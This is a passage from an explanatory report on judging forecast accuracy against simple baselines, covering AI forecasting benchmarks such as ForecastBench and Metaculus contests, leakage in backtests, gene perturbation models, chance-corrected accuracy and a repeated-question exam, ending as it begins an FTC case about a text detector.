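In July 2026 the Financial Times compared how well an AI forecasting system, market prices and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. This account comes from *Not So Fast* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. *Not So Fast* reports that the newspaper took precautions against leakage and that the AI system did about as well as the market, but no better.

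The system's written explanations suggest that it tied with the market because it used market odds. It relied heavily on market-based trackers for the April 2026 decision and cited market odds as a starting point for the September 2025 one. A forecaster who copies the market price will always tie with the market, so a tie is weak evidence of independent judgment. It does show that the system's forecasts were no less accurate than the market's.

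Good Judgment adds that superforecasters did better than the market, citing the September 2025 rate cut. They put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90%. This example is very weak evidence because the difference in scores is so small. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was only 0.0064 better than the market's, and one wrong forecast at 100% would have canceled the gains from 24 such successes.

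The Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the test could have covered only about 14 decisions. *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability* (Shi, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) concluded that even 20 hindcasts are too few to judge a seasonal weather forecast. Small samples also make it hard to detect whether a model is remembering outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which examines models that read old Federal Reserve statements, notes that a single year has too few differing outcomes to show whether a model remembers individual quarters.

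### Replayed markets

Some researchers use backtests for their speed but control what a model can read. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026 for *Hindcast*. For each of 216 past questions from the prediction market Polymarket, a model could search only posts and comments made before the forecast date.

Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best model, Qwen3-32B, went from 0.234 to 0.179. About half the events happened, so a suitable baseline is a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Relative to that baseline, the model's skill rose from 6% to 28%. Search helped most with sports and awards. It worsened forecasts about whether a song would reach number one, because the models took fans' enthusiasm as evidence. Without search, they had stayed near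 the low base rate and were usually right.

The archive prevents leaks through search, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that, even with such controls, a model could still have learned the outcomes in training. Ye and colleagues addressed this risk by using models older than the questions. All nine were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the best current models forecast.

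The choice of questions is a bigger weakness. The researchers kept only questions for which the archive strongly supported the outcome that later occurred, which favors any model that relies heavily on Reddit posts. They also balanced the yes and no answers, although 83% of the resolved markets they started from had ended in "no". A model that overestimates the probability of unlikely events would do worse on ordinary markets than on this balanced set. The published tables also omit the market's Brier score, so readers can't tell whether any model beat it.

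Other designs control the forecaster's information differently. *WorldReasoner* (2026) uses a store of dated articles, much like the Reddit archive. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) lets the forecaster use the open web and has a language model block pages that reveal later events. This gives the forecaster more to read, but it can also get information about later events from any page the filter misses.

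### Simulated worlds

A simulated future can't leak, because it doesn't exist until someone runs the simulation. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used a city-building game, a strategy game and a model of epidemics. They ran each simulation to a certain point, wrote a report on the state of its world and asked 24 language models what would happen next. Then they ran each simulation forward from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers.

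Repeated runs give evaluators a good estimate of an event's true probability, which they never have for real events. If an event happened in 15 of 1,000 runs, its probability was about 1.5%. Evaluators can then score a forecast *p* against the true probability *q* with (*p* − *q*)², the part of the expected Brier score that a forecaster controls. They can also test forecasts of rare events without waiting years for enough of them to happen.

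Every model overestimated the probability of rare events in the city game. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%. For events of moderate probability, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate from other simulated cities. No model beat the base rate in the strategy game, where the best model's average excess error was 0.103, compared with 0.074 for the base rate. In the epidemic simulation without vaccination, only 7 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the report.

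Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models were given only a written summary while the simulation continued from its complete state. Lee and colleagues also requested the lowest available reasoning settings, so the models might have done better with more reasoning. The models may have learned the rules of these well-known games in training, though their training data can't have included these particular continuations.

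Whether simulated results carry over to real events is less certain. The models' ranking in simulation correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus's live leaderboard and 0.86 with Prophet Arena's, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench's. More capable models tend to do better on almost any test, which explains much of the agreement. After adjusting for general capability, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

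In both settings, the 75th-percentile forecasts were too low at some time ranges. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile about 25% of the time, but they did so 56% of the time at the longest range in the strategy game and 82% of the time at 20 weeks in historical US measles data.

### Which conclusions a past test can support

Leakage usually helps a forecaster, so a poor result on a past test is more trustworthy than a good one. The AIA Forecaster's loss to the market price is therefore stronger evidence than its tie with superforecasters. A tie or a win needs to be confirmed on questions that were still open when the system answered them.

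Tests on past events are also useful for comparing versions of the same system, as long as the change doesn't affect what information the system can get. Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten forecasts rather than using one improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Leakage probably doesn't explain this gain, because every forecast had the same access to the news. Adding their best search method improved the score from 0.1230 to 0.1140, but some of that gain could come from leakage, because search can return later information.

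Rankings of systems are less reliable, even on identical questions, because some systems, such as GPT-OSS-120B, exploit leaks more than others. Luck can also affect many questions at once. For example, the result of the 2024 US presidential election influenced the answers to many political and economic questions about 2025.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin flip that sets the chance of every event in a test to either two thirds or one third. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets an average logarithmic score of 0.69, where lower is better. A gambler who bets on one side of the coin scores 0.64 if right and 0.87 if wrong, which is worse on average. But with gamblers on both sides and enough questions, one of them will almost certainly finish first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that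 a gambler has to be lucky more than once.

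## Language-model forecasters tested on live questions

A system can't have seen the outcome of a question that is still open when it answers, but results on such questions come slowly and samples are small. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Two months later, an AI was reported to have won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. But most systems on ForecastBench do worse than a market price that the organizers show them, and Metaculus's professional forecasters finished the same summer slightly ahead of a team of the best AI systems. These results compare different forecasters on different questions, so they need not conflict.

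### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

ForecastBench issues 500 new yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from prediction sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, generated by a program from templates and public data on the economy, share prices, armed conflict and other subjects. One asked whether riots in the Philippines would become more frequent than their recent average. The leaderboard gives each half equal weight (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Most of the ForecastBench results below come from its tournament leaderboard, where developers may give their systems search tools, extra training or anything else that helps.

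New systems keep joining, so entrants answer different questions, and a plain average would favor those that got easier ones. The organizers therefore adjust each Brier score for difficulty. On a market question, they subtract the Brier score of the market price, which serves as the measure of difficulty. If a system forecasts 80%, the market price is 70% and the event happens, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, and the adjusted score is −0.05. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates question difficulty and forecaster ability together from how well each forecaster did on each question they answered.

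The leaderboard shows the result as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect forecasts get an index of 100, a constant forecast of 50% gets 50, and complete confidence in the wrong answer every time gets 0. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but has an index of 51, so an index of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of the forecasts were right.

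Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected this in March 2026 after two readers objected. On a single question, the square root turns the Brier score back into absolute error, which rewards exaggerated probabilities. This hardly matters here because the organizers average over hundreds of questions before taking the root. Even with ten independent questions, a forecaster's best strategy is very close to reporting honest probabilities. The index also ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score.

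### Parity in July 2026

The top system in July, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

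A high p-value can mean either that two forecasters are equally good or that the test had too few questions to tell them apart. The Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and warns that its comparison relies on an extrapolation from 2024 that grows less reliable with time.

Progress was nonetheless faster than the organizers had expected. In March 2026, their trend line projected parity for May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

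The July post makes two stronger claims. It reports that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI to do so among those it names, and that 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard, which scores only dataset questions and admits systems after about ten days. These early rankings can change. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but three of them had dropped below by mid-April.

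### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to dispute claims that AI systems match them. But its main factual points are sound, and the benchmark's organizers had disclosed most of them first. The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, so superforecasters and today's AI systems have not answered any of the same questions. Bastani and colleagues had already acknowledged that this was true even of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

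Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 round understated what superforecasters can do. They faced many questions under severe time pressure, and they didn't work in teams or update their forecasts as news came in. About eight people answered each question, whereas even a basic commercial order gets 16 or more. Developers now know the templates for the dataset questions and can practice on them. All of this would favor AI in the comparison, but nobody has measured by how much.

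Its complaint about the market questions is also fair. The Institute values these questions because they often require judgment about one-off events, but some have been close to dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would settle much of this, but it had published no results by early December.

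### What copying the market price is worth

The market price is the obvious reference forecast for a market question, and a demanding one. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that an analysis of about a million questions found that crowd forecasts generally matched observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some important areas.

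ForecastBench also shows tournament entrants the market price, usually from ten days before forecasts were due, so a model can do well by repeating it. GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions in the 2025 results. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a forecaster would score by copying the market price. According to the benchmark's public code, the organizers subtract the price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question, then add back the price's average Brier score over all market questions (0.0769 in August 2026). A forecaster who submitted the price from the due date would have an adjusted score of 0 and a final Brier score of 0.0769, which gives an index of 72.3. The displayed price is ten days older and its Brier score is 0.0076 worse,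 so copying it gives an index of 70.9.

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Copy of the displayed price | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| ForecastBench's own models, shown the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
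| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |

The organizers run their own models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. Seeing the price raises the models' scores by about 16 points, far more than the difference between any two entries at the top of the leaderboard, but they would have scored even higher by submitting the price unchanged. An index of 68.1 corresponds to a skill of 1 − 0.102/0.085, or about −20%, relative to the displayed price.

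The figure of 51.5 comes from standard models without search or other tools, so without the price they had to forecast events from their training data. A system that can read current news should do much better, which makes the figure less bad than it looks.

On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. Their skill score relative to the market price is 1 − 0.0830/0.1003, or about 17%. The table would give 22%, because it combines their lead of 0.0173 with a market average from easier questions.

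That average also rose from about 0.056 in April to 0.077 in August as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over the same period, although their forecasts and outcomes had hardly changed (one more of their questions resolved). In April, Good Judgment said the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', 0.059 against 0.039. With August's average, the same gap of 0.020 would make the AI's error only a third larger. Ratios and index points therefore can't be compared across dates, though gaps in the adjusted Brier score can.

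### Checking the re-analysis

Dominus is a pseudonym, so the method needs checking against the organizers' documents, and they support its main points. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions and that tournament models are given a price about ten days old. Applying the formula from Kučinskas and colleagues to Dominus's figures gives the published index for the superforecasters. The counts of winning and losing entries are harder to confirm because they come from Dominus's own processing of 423,396 forecasts, though the data and code are public.

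Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Dominus describes this as losing to the price they were shown, but the test uses adjusted scores, which compare each entry with the later price on the due date. A system that copied the displayed price would lose to the due-date price by 0.0076 on average, and could be among the 442 if it had answered enough questions. The number that did significantly worse than the displayed price is probably lower than 442.

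Of the 273 entries on the August leaderboard, 204 had an index no higher than that of a forecast copying the displayed price. The due-date price is a fairer reference for systems that can search the web, because they can look up the current price before submitting. Against that reference, 239 of the 273 entries did no better than a forecast copying the price.

Forecasts that closely match the market price weren't necessarily copied from it. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of its forecasts. But about half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and two forecasters who independently think an event is nearly impossible will often give almost the same number.

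A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. Vaticinus Research (2026) tested for this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* by measuring how much adding a model's forecast to the price improved the prediction. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, frontier models improved the logarithmic score by about 0.001 per question, with no upward trend. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09.

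The contrast is large, but the human figure comes from only one round, and Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems itself. The model average also comes mostly from standard models. Outside entries with research tools did somewhat better, though the preprint describes that evidence as fragile. Their better results would fit with those of Alur and colleagues, who found that combining market prices with forecasts from the AIA Forecaster, a search-based system, improved on the prices alone.

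### Paired comparisons and bootstrap intervals

The reliability of a 0.0173 lead on 57 questions depends on how much Brier scores vary from one question to the next, and they vary widely. On ForecastBench's market questions, the squared errors of the market price have a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the superforecasters and the market had each answered a different set of 57 questions, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 0.028, and the lead would be too small to distinguish from chance.

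A paired comparison scores the superforecasters and the market on the same questions. The evaluator subtracts the market's squared error from the superforecasters' on each question, then averages the differences. An unexpected outcome usually increases both errors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the variation. Here, this reduces the standard error to about 0.009.

Dominus measured that uncertainty with a bootstrap, which takes four steps:

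1. Draw 57 questions at random from the 57, allowing repeats.
2. Average the paired differences for that draw.
3. Repeat 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The superforecasters' interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, where negative means better than the market. This corresponds to a skill of roughly 2% to 35%, so their lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

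Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.0220, with an interval for the difference from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The system and the superforecasters answered different questions, so they can only be compared by how much each beat the market price. On that measure, the system leads by 0.0220 − 0.0173 = 0.0047. Each of the two results has a standard error of about 0.009, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.012, and this first AI lead on market questions could easily be due to chance.

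Using the market as the link also assumes that the market adjusts equally well for easy and hard questions. Dominus found that this isn't quite true, since most forecasters come closest to the market on questions where the market's forecast is least certain. Correcting for this moved the superforecasters' result only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### Correlated questions

The bootstrap treats each question as independent, so its intervals are too narrow when one event decides many questions at once. For example, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that on the eve of the US midterms, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 Senate races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, a skill of 15%.

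Most of that lead came from four races in which the superforecasters were more confident of a Democratic win:

| Race | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.0059 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.0028 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.0023 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.0012 |

The Democrats won all four races, which together account for about 0.012 of the 0.015 lead. The superforecasters may have had four separate insights, but a single correct hunch that the polls understated the Democrats would produce the same pattern. If the national mood had gone the other way, the superforecasters could have lost on all four.

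If the differences on any two races have a correlation of *r*, then *n* races carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 16 races carry about as much information as three independent ones. The result in Alaska, where counting was unfinished, could also change both scores by more than the gap between them. The figures assume a Democratic win there, and a Republican win would have raised the scores to 0.108 and 0.130.

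An evaluator can allow for correlation by resampling whole groups of related questions, such as all those about one election, instead of single questions. The superforecasters' 57 ForecastBench questions all come from one round, so their interval of 2% to 35% is probably too narrow.

### Testing 527 entries at once

If a forecaster is exactly as good as the market, the 95% interval for the difference in their scores will still fall entirely on the forecaster's side of zero 2.5% of the time, so some forecasters will appear to beat the market if enough are tested. Dominus counts 90 entries that could plausibly match the market price. If all of them did, about two would be significantly ahead by chance. Exactly two are: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

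Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%. The correction ranks the p-values and sets stricter limits for smaller ones. With 527 tests, a single entry could count as beating the market only with a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. No entry comes close, and none demonstrably beats the market after correction, while 442 still do significantly worse than the market.

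The correction can be too strict for a forecaster whom the evaluator had reason to single out beforehand. Dominus argues that this applies to both leaders, because other people had named them in July. That is right for the superforecasters, who were chosen for their record in earlier tournaments and were the benchmark's human reference from the start. The argument is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Institute named because it topped a leaderboard based on many of the same questions. The system's p-value of 0.004 is therefore too low. Only its results on questions that resolve after July would be a clean test.

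### Metaculus's contests with professional forecasters

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having people and AI systems, which it calls bots, answer the same questions at about the same time. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), where each probability is the one that team gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

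The table gives the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). To make them easier to interpret, the third column shows the probability that would produce each score if the professionals had given the outcome 70%.

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of 70% | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% | No |
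| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% | No |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points has a two-sided p-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could easily be as much as six points in either direction. The improvement from spring to summer isn't significant either (p = 0.784), but the jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be noise.

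*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring contest, whose design addresses several of Good Judgment's complaints. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus also picked the bot team by its results on other questions, so the ten bots weren't selected for good luck on the 99 questions that counted.

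Even so, 99 questions are too few to detect a small difference. If results varied as much as they did in the spring, a contest would need about 1,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points.

The spring result also depends on how the forecasts are scored. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, which would be statistically significant in a test that counted only wins and losses. But the bots won many of their questions by wider margins, which brought the average scores close together. The professionals were the better choice for anyone who wanted the better forecast most often, but there was little reason to prefer either team if the main concern was avoiding large errors.

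When Good Judgment disputed the parity claim in July, it cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led "by a large margin". That was true of the seasons published by then, but Metaculus has since posted the spring results, in September, and the summer results, on December 1. These newer results are now the best evidence that the parity claim is roughly right, because they don't rely on human forecasts from 2024. They cover mostly short-term questions, so they don't test how well either side would forecast events several years away.

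### The AI win in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won it for the first time. In the spring Cup, people had taken the top two places and a system from the startup Preseen had come third.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, before the summer Cup ended, a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. The 40-point lead is small, because on this kind of logarithmic scale a forecaster gains about that much by giving 60% instead of 40% to the outcome of a single question. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cups to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

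Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the Cup has only about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck. The winner of a contest with many entrants is usually lucky as well as skilled. If the ten leading forecasters were equally skilled and five of them were bots, a bot would win half of all Cups. The result is good evidence that bots are among the leading forecasters, but weak evidence that the winner is more skilled than the people ranked just below it.

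### Why the results are compatible

Most of the 527 ForecastBench entries are standard models, many of them old, so their losses to the market are weak evidence about a system built for forecasting. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both appear somewhat more accurate than the market price, but it is unclear from the data which of the two is better.

The comparison also depends on whether forecasters are scored as teams or individually. In the summer contest, the ten bots together almost equaled the ten professionals, but four of the professionals individually outscored every bot. Combining forecasts cancels some of each bot's errors, so a company that runs one bot shouldn't expect the performance of a team of ten. Combining helps only if the bots are good, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

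The professionals' narrow lead over the bot team and the bot's victory in the Cup are consistent with people and AI systems having similar skill. If their skill were equal, each side would have about an even chance of winning each contest, so a split result would be unremarkable. A human could easily win the next Cup, which Metaculus (2026) has scheduled to end on January 1, 2027, even if AI forecasting has not become any worse.

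By November, Alexander (2026) was citing ForecastBench and the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* to support the claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The evidence supports the claim that the best specialized systems equal top humans on short-term questions, with a margin of error of several points on Metaculus's scale, but it doesn't yet show that AI forecasters beat them.

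## Published accuracy claims checked against trivial baselines

ForecastBench's forecasts are public, so an outsider could compare 527 entries with the market price. Most accuracy claims are published without the underlying forecasts, so checking one requires a new study. Researchers and regulators have done such studies of models in biology, a commercial text detector and hospital software.

### Gene perturbation models and the average response

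Biologists can turn a gene's activity up or down in a cell, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Nobody can test every combination of genes in the laboratory, so researchers train deep-learning models to predict the results.

*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced GEARS, one of the best-known models. Its developers reported that it predicted the effects of single-gene perturbations better than an older deep-learning model called CPA, a simple network model, and a forecast of no change.

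Weather forecasters call a forecast of no change persistence. A weather verifier would also have asked for a comparison with climatology, which here means the average response to all the perturbations in the training data. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) includes that comparison and several others.

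The first test used 100 single genes and 124 gene pairs. Seven deep-learning models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline added the two single-gene effects. If raising gene A increases a third gene's activity by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale, and raising gene B increases it by 0.5, the baseline predicts an increase of 1.5 for the pair. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

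Adding the separate effects can't predict interactions, where a pair's combined effect differs from that sum. Interactions made up about 4% of the measurements (5,035 of 124,000), and finding them would be a good reason to use a complex model. But none of the models found them better than the forecast of no change. That forecast does surprisingly well because most interactions make the combined effect smaller than the sum, and "no change" is always an extreme guess in that direction.

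For single genes whose perturbations were absent from the training data, none of the deep-learning models consistently beat the average-response baseline. The best predictions came from a linear model that used perturbation data from a different cell line, so additional perturbation data did help.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think the original comparisons may have been easy. CPA was not designed to predict unseen perturbations, and the linear model in the tests of scGPT, another leading system, seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. They also asked the models' developers to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse, so the published figures use the original code. The study covers only four data sets, all from cancer cells.

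Other groups got similar results. In a 2025 Pfizer study, Wong, Hill and Moccia found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep-learning models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). On *Systema*, a benchmark covering ten data sets, simple averages performed about as well as three established models.

### The dispute over metrics

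Defenders of the models reply that the metrics were at fault. *Diversity by Design* (2025) examines why the average response scores so well even though it ignores which gene was perturbed. One reason is that many perturbations have a common effect. A popular metric is the correlation between the predicted and observed changes from untreated cells. If the common effect and the gene-specific effect are uncorrelated and have equal variance, predicting only the common effect gives a correlation of √(1/2), or 0.71. Similarly, the forecaster in the two-island example gained apparent skill by knowing the climates. Measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead removes the common effect, so predicting it no longer raises the score.

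Miller and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, tested 13 metrics on 14 data sets. They call a metric "well-calibrated" if it clearly separates uninformative predictions from a near-repeat of the experiment. This is unrelated to the calibration of probabilities. Mean squared error and the correlation above often failed this test. On metrics that passed, the deep-learning models beat the average response, "no change" and linear baselines, and sometimes even the sum of single effects.

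One of those metrics gives more weight to the genes that changed most in the experiment, so it rewards exaggerated predictions, as in the forecaster's dilemma. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) make a similar objection to scoring only the most changed genes, because that leaves out all the negative examples.

Miller and colleagues also favor metrics based on ranks. These can show whether a model distinguishes one perturbation from another, but a model can do well on them and still get the size of the effects wrong. Results from 2026 fit this pattern. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* sorted predictions from nine data sets by how much of the repeatable signal a simple baseline captured. Baselines nearly solved about 40% of cases and did poorly on about 30%. On that 30%, GEARS, scGPT and a third model were better than the baselines at predicting which genes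 respond and in which direction, but not at predicting the size of the response. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the baselines because it includes only cases in which they did poorly.

In *OCCAM* (2026), a November paper on a new model, Occam was better than four other trained models and four simple baselines at telling perturbations apart across three cell-line settings. It ranked first in 8 of 12 comparisons among the trained models, but in only 5 once the simple baselines were included. On one unfamiliar cell line, all five trained models had average errors at least ten times as large as the error from predicting the average untreated cell (0.142 to 0.200, against 0.014).

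*The Delta Gap* (November 2026) found that a trivial linear baseline outperformed every deep-learning variant it tested, including GEARS, whose predicted changes had a correlation of only 0.076 with the real ones. The other variants were fairly simple, so the result is weak evidence about the newest systems. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) found that the choice of metric also reversed rankings for predicting cells' responses to new drugs. It used a contest's official metric, so the researchers could not choose one that suited them.

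The April 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out". The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that some deep-learning models distinguish perturbations better than an average can. However, a laboratory that needs to know the size of an effect should first compare any model with the average response and the linear baselines.

### Chance correction and missing inputs

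On multiple-choice tests, the simplest reference is a random guess. With *k* options, chance-corrected accuracy is the ordinary skill score with 1/*k* as the reference:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 after correction for guessing on a test with two options per question, 0.47 with four and 0.56 with ten. An examiner gets the same result on questions with *k* options by giving 1 point for a right answer, subtracting 1/(*k* − 1) for a wrong one and averaging over the questions, so that a random guess scores zero on average. The correction doesn't change the ranking of models on a single test if every question has the same number of options, but it matters when comparing or averaging tests with different numbers of options.

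Random guessing is often too easy a reference, because the questions can contain clues to their answers. Evaluators can check for this by removing the input that a model supposedly needs, such as the image or the passage, and scoring the new answers. For example, Paleka and colleagues' small model got up to 80% of four-option forecasting questions right without the news articles. Suppose a system that reads the articles gets 90%. Its chance-corrected accuracy, which uses 25% as the reference, is 0.87, but its skill is 0.50 when the reference is 80%.

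The same check works in biology. Some researchers ask language models whether perturbing one gene will change another gene's activity, and in which direction. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a majority vote that always gives the most common answer for the second gene, whichever gene is perturbed. It was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data. A model with 75% accuracy on a curated benchmark may therefore have learned nothing about perturbations.

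A model's score without the image or passage is a better reference than chance, and developers can calculate it before they publish a score. A high score on this test doesn't prove that the model ignores the image or passage when it is there. The model may know the answer from general knowledge, or may have seen the question in training.

### Humanity's First Exam

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a model gets the same question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times.

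The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four for each question in a family. The same five models averaged 86% on this score, which even occasional mistakes lower sharply. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, four answers drawn from those six have only a one in three chance of all being right.

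The last column of the table shows what the 16-answer score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Family, 16 tries | 16 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

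The models are much more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varies between tries. It fails about 2% of the questions almost every time, and its score falls to 92.4% mainly because one failed question makes a whole family of four count as failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed all six times and half from questions it failed only some of the time.

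The drop from about 97% to 86% is therefore no evidence that the first figure was wrong, because the two figures measure different things. The second is more useful to a company that needs every step of an automated task to succeed.

Four people tried each original question once, and on the questions in the final exam they were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the five best models. That figure is inflated because Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated tries, so neither has a human baseline. A person with 90.8% accuracy and independent errors would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, with one try at each.

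The researchers also selected for questions that models failed. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and they chose variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after this selection, which makes the comparison between those 16 fairer. But the questions were still chosen to be hard for AI, so error rates on everyday questions are probably lower.

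### The "98 percent" text detector

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and its website claimed 98.3% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for this claim. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, explains where the number came from.

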